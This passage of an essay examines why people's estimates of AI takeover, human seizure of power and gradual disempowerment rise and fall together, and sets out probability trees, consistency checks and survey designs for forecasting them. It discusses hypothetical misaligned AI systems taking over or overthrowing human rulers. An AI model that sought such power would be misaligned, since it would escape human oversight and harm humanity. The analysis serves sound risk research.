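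Loyalty to a group can have the same effect. Joshi cites a 2003 study by Cohen in which people's attitudes to a social policy depended almost entirely on what their own party had said about it. The party's position also changed what they assumed the facts to be. Participants denied that their party's position had influenced them, but believed that it influenced other people. If groups that form around views of AI inspire similar loyalty, someone who joins because of one risk may adopt the group's views on the others.

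MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a way to recognise such packages in a 2007 essay, *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*. The evidence on a simple question of fact can be one-sided because only one answer is true. But a policy has many consequences, and there is no reason to expect them to be all good or all bad. A ban on very large AI training runs, for example, might lower the risk of takeover, delay new medicines, and give government inspectors powers they could abuse. So it is not suspicious for someone to think all the evidence points to a high risk of takeover, but it is more suspicious if they also think the ban would delay nothing worth having and that no government would abuse it.

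### Two longer arguments

The tensions are easier to find in longer works. *AI as Normal Technology* is one of the best-known reassuring accounts of AI's future, but Narayanan and Kapoor are reassured partly because they are pessimistic about how quickly organisations can adopt new tools. Slow adoption delays benefits as well as harms. Their proposal to promote diffusion could speed up both, which would weaken one reason for expecting job losses to be gradual.

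*The Problem*, by MIRI, is among the gloomiest accounts, but it also combines beliefs that raise some risks with beliefs that lower others. If MIRI is right to doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence, a dictatorship built on one is less likely. MIRI's proposed worldwide halt would work only if governments could agree on it and enforce it, so MIRI can't give an entirely gloomy answer to Heninger's questions about governance. A government strong enough to stop every secret AI project would also be better able to oppress its citizens.

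None of this makes either work inconsistent. Narayanan and Kapoor can favour faster adoption where it helps defenders most, and MIRI can accept a somewhat higher risk of government abuse in return for a much lower risk of extinction. But *AI as Normal Technology* and *The Problem* give readers little reason to move every risk estimate in the same direction. Two examples can't show how common such mixed views are, but they suggest that the risk estimates of people who argue carefully about AI don't always follow a general factor of doom.

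### Do clusters of belief count against their members?

Some philosophers argue that people should be less confident in their beliefs if those beliefs cluster together despite being about unrelated subjects. Joshi uses a survey in which 406 people rated nine political claims. The correlation between wanting a higher minimum wage and believing that the police unfairly target African Americans was 0.44, although neither belief seems to support the other much. A single factor, roughly left versus right, accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers.

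Joshi illustrates the problem by imagining a difficult physics test given to physicists and laypeople. The physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, while the laypeople's would be scattered because they would mostly be guessing. Superior knowledge on one side of American politics should likewise produce one cluster, but there are two, with opposite answers. If one side is right about all nine claims, the other is wrong about all nine, and someone guessing at random would have only a 1 in 512 chance of getting them all wrong.

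A basic mistake can make someone wrong many times. In Joshi's example, an engineer who uses the wrong value for the moon's gravity gets one calculation after another wrong. But Joshi finds it hard to think of a mistake that would lead to the wrong answer on abortion, wages and guns alike. More plausibly, something unrelated to the truth has shaped both clusters, so people in either should moderate their views. Michael Huemer made a similar argument in 2016.

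The argument applies to AI only where beliefs are unrelated. A mistaken forecast of AI capability is like the engineer's mistake, because it could make someone wrong about takeover, coups and unemployment at once. The argument is stronger against people whose views on AI takeover predict their views on whether AI companies should pay artists for using their work, since the two questions have little to do with each other.

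One reply is that shared values explain why the beliefs cluster. The most promising version, in Joshi's view, draws on Jonathan Haidt's theory that liberals respond mainly to concerns about care and fairness, while conservatives also respond to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A page on Econlib describes earlier attempts of this kind, including George Lakoff's theory that people's political views come from unconscious ideas about the family. Values can explain why someone supports several policies. They also affect how concerned people are about AI, because concern depends partly on how bad an outcome would be. But they don't explain well why people's probability estimates are bundled, since valuing freedom more doesn't make a coup more likely.

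Another reply is that people can reasonably trust others. The article *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that someone who cares only about accuracy may still trust their own side more, because they infer that its members are more likely to be right. Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, goes further, arguing that finding yourself in a cluster should make you more confident that all your beliefs are true.

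Hedden's argument rests on a simple model. Some people think for themselves, and each has a better than even chance of answering any question correctly. The others choose an opinion leader at random and copy all of the leader's answers. Suppose there are 10,000 independent thinkers and seven yes-or-no questions, and each thinker has a 60% chance of getting each question right. About 280 will get all seven right, about 187 will give any particular set of answers with one mistake, and only about 16 will get everything wrong. The independent thinkers therefore cluster around the truth, and any other cluster must consist mainly of people who copied a leader. Anyone who is right about everything is almost certainly in a cluster, so learning that you are in one is evidence that you are right about everything.

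Members of the mistaken cluster get the same good news, however, so nobody can use it to work out which cluster they are in. The model also assumes that the independent thinkers make their mistakes independently of each other, but people who forecast AI risk often read the same essays and talk to the same researchers. If a hundred of them adopt one analyst's estimates, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the analyst's own.

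Hedden also points out that opposing political camps agree on a vast number of questions, such as whether slavery should be illegal. We notice the disputed questions because people disagree about them, so someone can be wrong about all of them without being wrong about politics in general. The same is true of AI, where the sceptics and concerned experts who debated each other in 2023 disagreed sharply about catastrophe but gave nearly identical forecasts of AI's abilities by 2100.

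### Suspiciously convenient beliefs

The philosopher Alex Worsnip is more interested in whether a belief suits the person who holds it. Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* describes a billionaire who has become convinced that income tax is theft. It also describes a socialist politician with close ties to trade unions, who supports trade barriers to protect workers at home. Many economists say such barriers keep people in poor countries poor, but the politician believes the barriers help those people too, and so never has to choose between the two groups.

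Beliefs about AI can be convenient in the same way. An AI developer may find it comforting to believe that better alignment will prevent both takeover and misuse, as may someone campaigning to halt AI development to believe that a halt would prevent every danger and that AI wouldn't have produced many cures anyway.

Worsnip regards convenience as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which wanting to believe something affects which evidence people look for and how much weight they give it. People seldom notice themselves doing this, so their sincerity is weak evidence that they are unbiased.

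Suspicion of bias grows with the number of convenient beliefs a person holds. Suppose that half of the people in some position are biased and always reach the convenient conclusion, while the other half reach it 50% of the time. If one of these people holds one convenient belief, the chance that they are biased rises from 50% to 67%. Five convenient beliefs raise it to 97% if an unbiased person would have to reach each one separately. But if one shared premise settles all five questions, the five beliefs count as only one piece of evidence, and the chance stays at 67%. Someone who gives every AI risk a high estimate because they expect very capable AI is therefore much less suspect than someone who needs a different argument for each.

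Worsnip concludes that people who notice that one of their beliefs is convenient should become less confident in it, but need not give it up. Some philosophers disagree, and say that people should ignore convenience and keep a belief exactly when the arguments and evidence support it. Worsnip thinks this advice suits ideal reasoners better than real ones. Motivated reasoning distorts how strong people think the evidence is, so a biased person who tried to follow the advice would probably keep the belief.

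### Telling bias from a common cause

Bias and disagreement about capability can both make risk estimates rise and fall together, but they should differ in ways researchers could observe.

| Observation | If people disagree about capability | If people are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of AI's risks and benefits | Higher estimates of risk go with higher estimates of benefit | Higher estimates of risk go with lower estimates of benefit |
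| News that alignment is easier than expected | Takeover estimates fall and coup estimates rise | Both fall |
| Less time to answer | Little change | Stronger bundling |
| Gloomy questions that don't depend on AI | Little correlation with AI risk estimates | Clear correlation |
| Considerations against one's own side | People name some readily | People name few or none |

Comparing risks with benefits may be the most useful of these tests, because the two explanations predict opposite results. People who expect AI to outperform every scientist should expect greater dangers and more cures than people who expect it to stay weak. People who judge AI by their feelings should expect either great dangers and few cures or the reverse. The question about benefits would have to assume that no catastrophe happens first, since a takeover could prevent the cures. A negative correlation still wouldn't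 prove bias, because someone who thinks governments are incompetent might expect them to fail to prevent disasters and also to delay new medicines.

The effect of time pressure also has more than one possible explanation. People in a hurry may rely more on their feelings, or they may fail to notice that obedient AI would be useful to a dictator. To separate the two, researchers could explain this trade-off to half of the participants before asking for their estimates. People who had overlooked it should then bundle their estimates less, while people strongly committed to one side might bundle them as much as before.

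An experiment could also look for the reversals that Baron found. Researchers could tell all participants that AI models have become much better at following their operators' instructions, but half would read this in an argument for faster development and half in an argument for a halt. Participants might reasonably trust one of these sources more than the other, and so change their estimates of the probability of a human coup by different amounts. But if the news lowered the estimate in one group and raised it in the other, the argument's conclusion would be affecting how people interpreted the fact.

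The studies by Baron and by Finucane and colleagues give a rough sense of how strongly bias could correlate risk estimates in ordinary surveys. Suppose two risk estimates had a correlation of 0.46. If matching people on their views of AI capability and institutions reduced it to 0.10, a bias as weak as the one in Baron's experiment could account for the rest. If the correlation fell only to 0.40, explaining the rest would require a bias several times as strong or another common cause that the researchers had missed.

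## How can someone build a consistent set of AI risk estimates?

A forecaster who worries about these biases can estimate the premises first and calculate the risks from them. Heninger recommends something similar as the alternative to a general sense of doom. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the outcomes so that no future counts under two of them, for instance by counting only whichever lasting loss of control happens first.
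2. Choose one date for all the outcomes.
3. List the premises that affect more than one outcome, such as how capable AI becomes.
4. Estimate the chance of each outcome under each combination of premises.
5. Multiply each of these chances by the probability of its combination, then add up the results for each outcome.

The definitions can take a lot of work. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turned experts' worries about AI into questions that a judge could settle. Its question about AI systems taking over administrative decisions needed five alternative tests. One was whether AI systems had kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

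### A tree with three premises

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that very capable AI will arrive in time to matter by 2100. If it arrives, they see a 40% chance of a fast takeoff and a 60% chance of operator alignment, and they treat all three premises as independent. The table shows the probability of each combination and the chance of each disaster within it. All the numbers are invented.

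| Future | Probability | AI takeover | Human seizure of power | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No very capable AI | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast takeoff, misaligned | 12.8% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Slow takeoff, misaligned | 19.2% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Fast takeoff, aligned | 19.2% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Slow takeoff, aligned | 28.8% | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| All futures | 100% | 10.2% | 8.6% | 5.8% |

The overall risk of AI takeover, for example, is 12.8% × 50% plus 19.2% × 20%, or 10.2%. The three risks add up to 24.6%, so this person should put the chance of avoiding all three disasters at 75.4%.

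The next table changes one premise at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| | AI takeover | Human seizure of power | Gradual disempowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 10.2% | 8.6% | 5.8% | 24.6% |
| Alignment at 90% | 2.6% | 13.0% | 8.6% | 24.2% |
| Fast takeoff at 80% | 14.1% | 12.5% | 1.9% | 28.5% |
| Very capable AI at 40% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 12.3% |

Good news about alignment lowers this person's estimate of takeover risk by three quarters and raises their estimates of the other two risks by half. Their total barely changes because they think one of the disasters happens 30% of the time if AI is aligned and 32% of the time if it is misaligned.

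A higher chance of a fast takeoff raises the risks of both AI takeover and humans seizing power, and cuts the risk of gradual disempowerment by two thirds. So if two people disagree only about takeoff speed, the one who expects a faster takeoff will give higher estimates for takeover and seizure and a lower one for gradual disempowerment. The total risk also rises, entirely because of misaligned AI. If AI is aligned, the chance of disaster is 30% at either speed, and speed affects only which disaster is likely.

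Halving the chance of very capable AI halves every risk. Of the three changes, only this one moves all the estimates in the same direction, so disagreement about capability can produce bundling if it is large enough compared with disagreement about alignment.

These lessons depend on the invented numbers. If the three chances in the aligned rows were a tenth as large, raising the chance of alignment from 60% to 90% would cut the total from 11.7% to 4.7%. Someone who dislikes what the tree implies about alignment can therefore identify which numbers produce that result and check whether they believe them.

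### What the tree leaves out

The premises may depend on each other. A fast takeoff leaves engineers less time to find a system's flaws, so the chance of alignment might be 45% in a fast takeoff and 70% in a slow one. The overall chance of alignment is still 60%, but the chance of AI takeover rises to 11.7% and the chance of gradual disempowerment rises to 6.7%, while the chance of humans seizing power falls to 7.7%.

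Several of the zeros are simplifications too. Over decades, misaligned AI systems might reduce human influence without attempting a takeover. If gradual disempowerment had a 10% chance in the row for slow takeoff and misaligned AI, its overall risk would rise by 1.9 percentage points.

Outcomes can also overlap if the forecaster stops counting only the one that happens first. If AI systems later overthrow a third of the human rulers who seize power, the chance that AI takeover ever happens is 13.1%, and the three risks add up to 27.5%. That sum counts futures with both takeovers twice, so the chance of at least one disaster is still 24.6%.

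Slow adoption of AI can delay a risk past the chosen date. If employers and governments adopted AI so slowly that half of the risk of gradual disempowerment fell after 2100, the estimate for 2100 would drop from 5.8% to 2.9%, though people's long-run prospects would be no better. A forecaster could see this by filling in the tree for both 2100 and 2150. Slow adoption would also be a reason to reconsider the other entries, since a seizure of power could be easier if defenders adopted AI late.

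A single number in each cell also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that averages mislead when conditional probabilities could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Someone who finds 1% and 50% equally credible estimates of a risk should bet as if it were 25.5%. But they should also expect good evidence to move that figure a long way, which would help readers to know.

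### Checking the numbers

Estimates for outcomes that exclude each other can't add up to more than 100%, and the same limit applies within every row of the tree. A more general check is to imagine betting against the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster gives the three disasters 10%, 9% and 6%, but puts the chance that any of them happens at only 15%. An opponent could sell the forecaster three bets for £25 in total, each paying £100 if its disaster happens. The opponent could then buy one bet from the forecaster for £15 that pays £100 if any of the three happens. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the opponent is sure to make £10.

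A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for someone who accepts them all at odds matching their own probabilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to test 15 language models on forecasts of share prices. The test can be run without knowing the outcomes, so it would work just as well for forecasts of events in 2100.

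Conditional estimates allow another check. In the tree, the risk of takeover is 16% if takeoff is fast and 6.4% if it is slow. The overall risk is a weighted average of these two, so it has to lie between them. Someone who directly estimates the overall risk at 25% has to change that estimate or at least one of the conditional ones. It helps to write down the direct estimate before doing any multiplication.

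The forecaster can also start from the good outcome. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a response to an earlier report by Carlsmith, argues that asking how catastrophe could happen may produce lower risk estimates than asking how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The tree gives a 75.4% chance of avoiding all three disasters. If the forecaster lists everything that would have to go right and arrives at 40%, the two estimates conflict, and neither is automatically better.

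A forecast can pass every consistency check and still be bad. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is consistent. Someone who gives every AI disaster a probability of zero is also consistent.

### Writing a future from coin tosses

Heninger suggests an exercise that tests whether the parts of a forecast fit together more than whether its arithmetic is right. The forecaster randomly picks the gloomy or the hopeful answer to each of the essay's nine questions about AI, then tries to write a plausible future that fits all nine answers.

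Suppose the coin flips produce four pessimistic answers: very capable AI arrives soon, values are hard to teach, small errors in values matter a great deal, and rules for AI research are hard to enforce. The other five are optimistic: takeoff is slow, AI accepts correction, minor failures come before catastrophic ones, an unsolved alignment problem would probably not cause extinction, and good rules are easy to design.

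In one story that fits, very capable AI arrives in 2030 and takes fifteen years to become far superhuman. The early systems have slightly wrong goals and cause some embarrassing accidents, but their makers correct them. Governments agree on sensible rules within a year. One government ignores the rules, and its leader abolishes elections for good, using AI systems that accept every correction. It seems hopeful that AI accepts correction, and in this story that helps prevent a disaster caused by the systems' wrong goals, but it also helps the leader take permanent power.

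If a forecaster can't think of any story in which two outcomes occur together, that also shows that they don't consider the outcomes independent. For example, a forecaster who can't imagine anyone enforcing rules during a three-week takeoff believes that governance depends on takeoff speed, so their tree should give governance a different probability in each takeoff-speed branch.

A convincing story is still weak evidence that its events are likely, because each added detail can make the story more vivid but also makes it less probable. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's proposal for connecting such stories to evidence. For each imagined future, the forecaster writes a cluster of questions whose answers will give early signs of whether that future is coming. For the story above, one might ask whether any government will refuse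 to sign an agreement on AI by 2029.

### Questions for a survey

Survey designers can ask for parts of the tree directly. *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* explains one format, the conditional pair, in which forecasters estimate the probability of an outcome twice, once assuming some event happens and once assuming it doesn't. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page on the forecasting platform Metaculus, has four such pairs, each linking a possible earlier event to AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

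A designer needs to ask about at least two outcomes to reveal a trade-off. They could ask how likely AI takeover and a human seizure of power each are if very capable AI would be aligned, and again if it would not. Someone who agreed with the tree would answer 0% for takeover and 14.4% for a human seizure of power if AI would be aligned, and 25.6% and 0% if it would not. If someone's answers showed that they expected alignment to lower both risks, the designer could ask why.

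The condition should be one that would change respondents' estimates. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, wrote 75 questions based on the interviews, and asked eight superforecasters how much the answer to each question would change their estimate of extinction from AI. On average, the questions due to be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. "Informative" means that the forecasters expected to change their minds, not that they would become more accurate, and eight people are a very small sample.

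People who disagree also tend to care about different premises. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that in the 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned experts, the concerned group's most important questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A survey built around one group's questions might miss what would change the other group's minds. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using another person's model structure and filling in one's own probabilities. A sceptic and a pessimist who did this could find the branch where they disagree.

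Whether a survey should ask related questions together depends on its purpose. When Andrews and Sarkar asked a model 14 related questions about a share price in separate sessions, its answers were slightly inconsistent. When they asked all 14 at once, the answers were almost fully consistent. Adding an irrelevant note, such as one saying that the user's gut feeling was about 70%, made them less consistent. People may respond differently, but a designer who wants considered estimates has some reason to put the questions on one page. A designer who wants to know how much people bundle beliefs by habit should ask half the sample all the questions together and the other half on separate occasions.

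### Do decomposed forecasts turn out more accurate?

Breaking a question into parts can make estimates much more accurate or much less accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating the parts of each quantity and multiplying them. For the number of car accidents in the United States each year, the typical direct estimate was wrong by a factor of 93, and the typical decomposed estimate by a factor of 1.9. For the number of Argentines who moved to the United States each year, decomposition increased the typical error from a factor of 4.9 to a factor of 47. Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six very large quantities but worsened them for three of the four small ones.

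MacGregor and Armstrong expect the method to work best when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. The overall risk from AI is clearly hard to estimate, but it is much less clear that anyone can estimate the chance of takeover after a fast takeoff with misaligned AI better than the chance of takeover overall. Errors may also share a cause, such as a hopeful temperament, and errors in the same direction compound when the parts are multiplied. For example, two factors that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high.

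Results from forecasting are similarly mixed. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split series such as car accidents and airline revenues by the forces driving them. This more than halved the error in nine series that fully or partly met the method's conditions and made little difference in three that did not. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI forecasters break questions about current events into subquestions. The forecasters' Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, improved from 0.141 to 0.132, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. But these questions were settled within about three months, and nobody has a comparable record for forecasts about 2100.

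People don't always revise a forecast when breaking it into parts shows that it's inconsistent. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people to forecast whether three public figures would take certain actions within 30 days, such as Theresa May calling an election. The participants then estimated each action's chance of success and the lowest chance of success at which the public figure would act. Nearly 64% gave estimates that conflicted with their own forecast at least once. When they could revise their forecasts, they resolved only about 13% of the conflicts.

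Making forecasts consistent does not reliably make them more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found that models whose conditional estimates fitted together better also tended to forecast better, with a correlation of up to 0.92. But adjusting one model's answers to make them consistent did not reliably improve its accuracy. Good forecasters may be consistent because they understand the subject, in which case making someone's estimates consistent won't improve their understanding.

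A tree with many stages can also mislead. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticises a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so the later probabilities should have been higher. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

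Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics on the same grounds. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did take the earlier stages into account, and that he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which someone lists many separate routes to disaster and gives each a moderate probability. Ten independent routes at 10% each make disaster 65% likely. A pessimist can inflate the total by listing more routes, just as an optimist can shrink it by adding more stages that must all happen. One way to check for either mistake is to merge a few routes or stages and estimate them again as one. The total should stay about the same.
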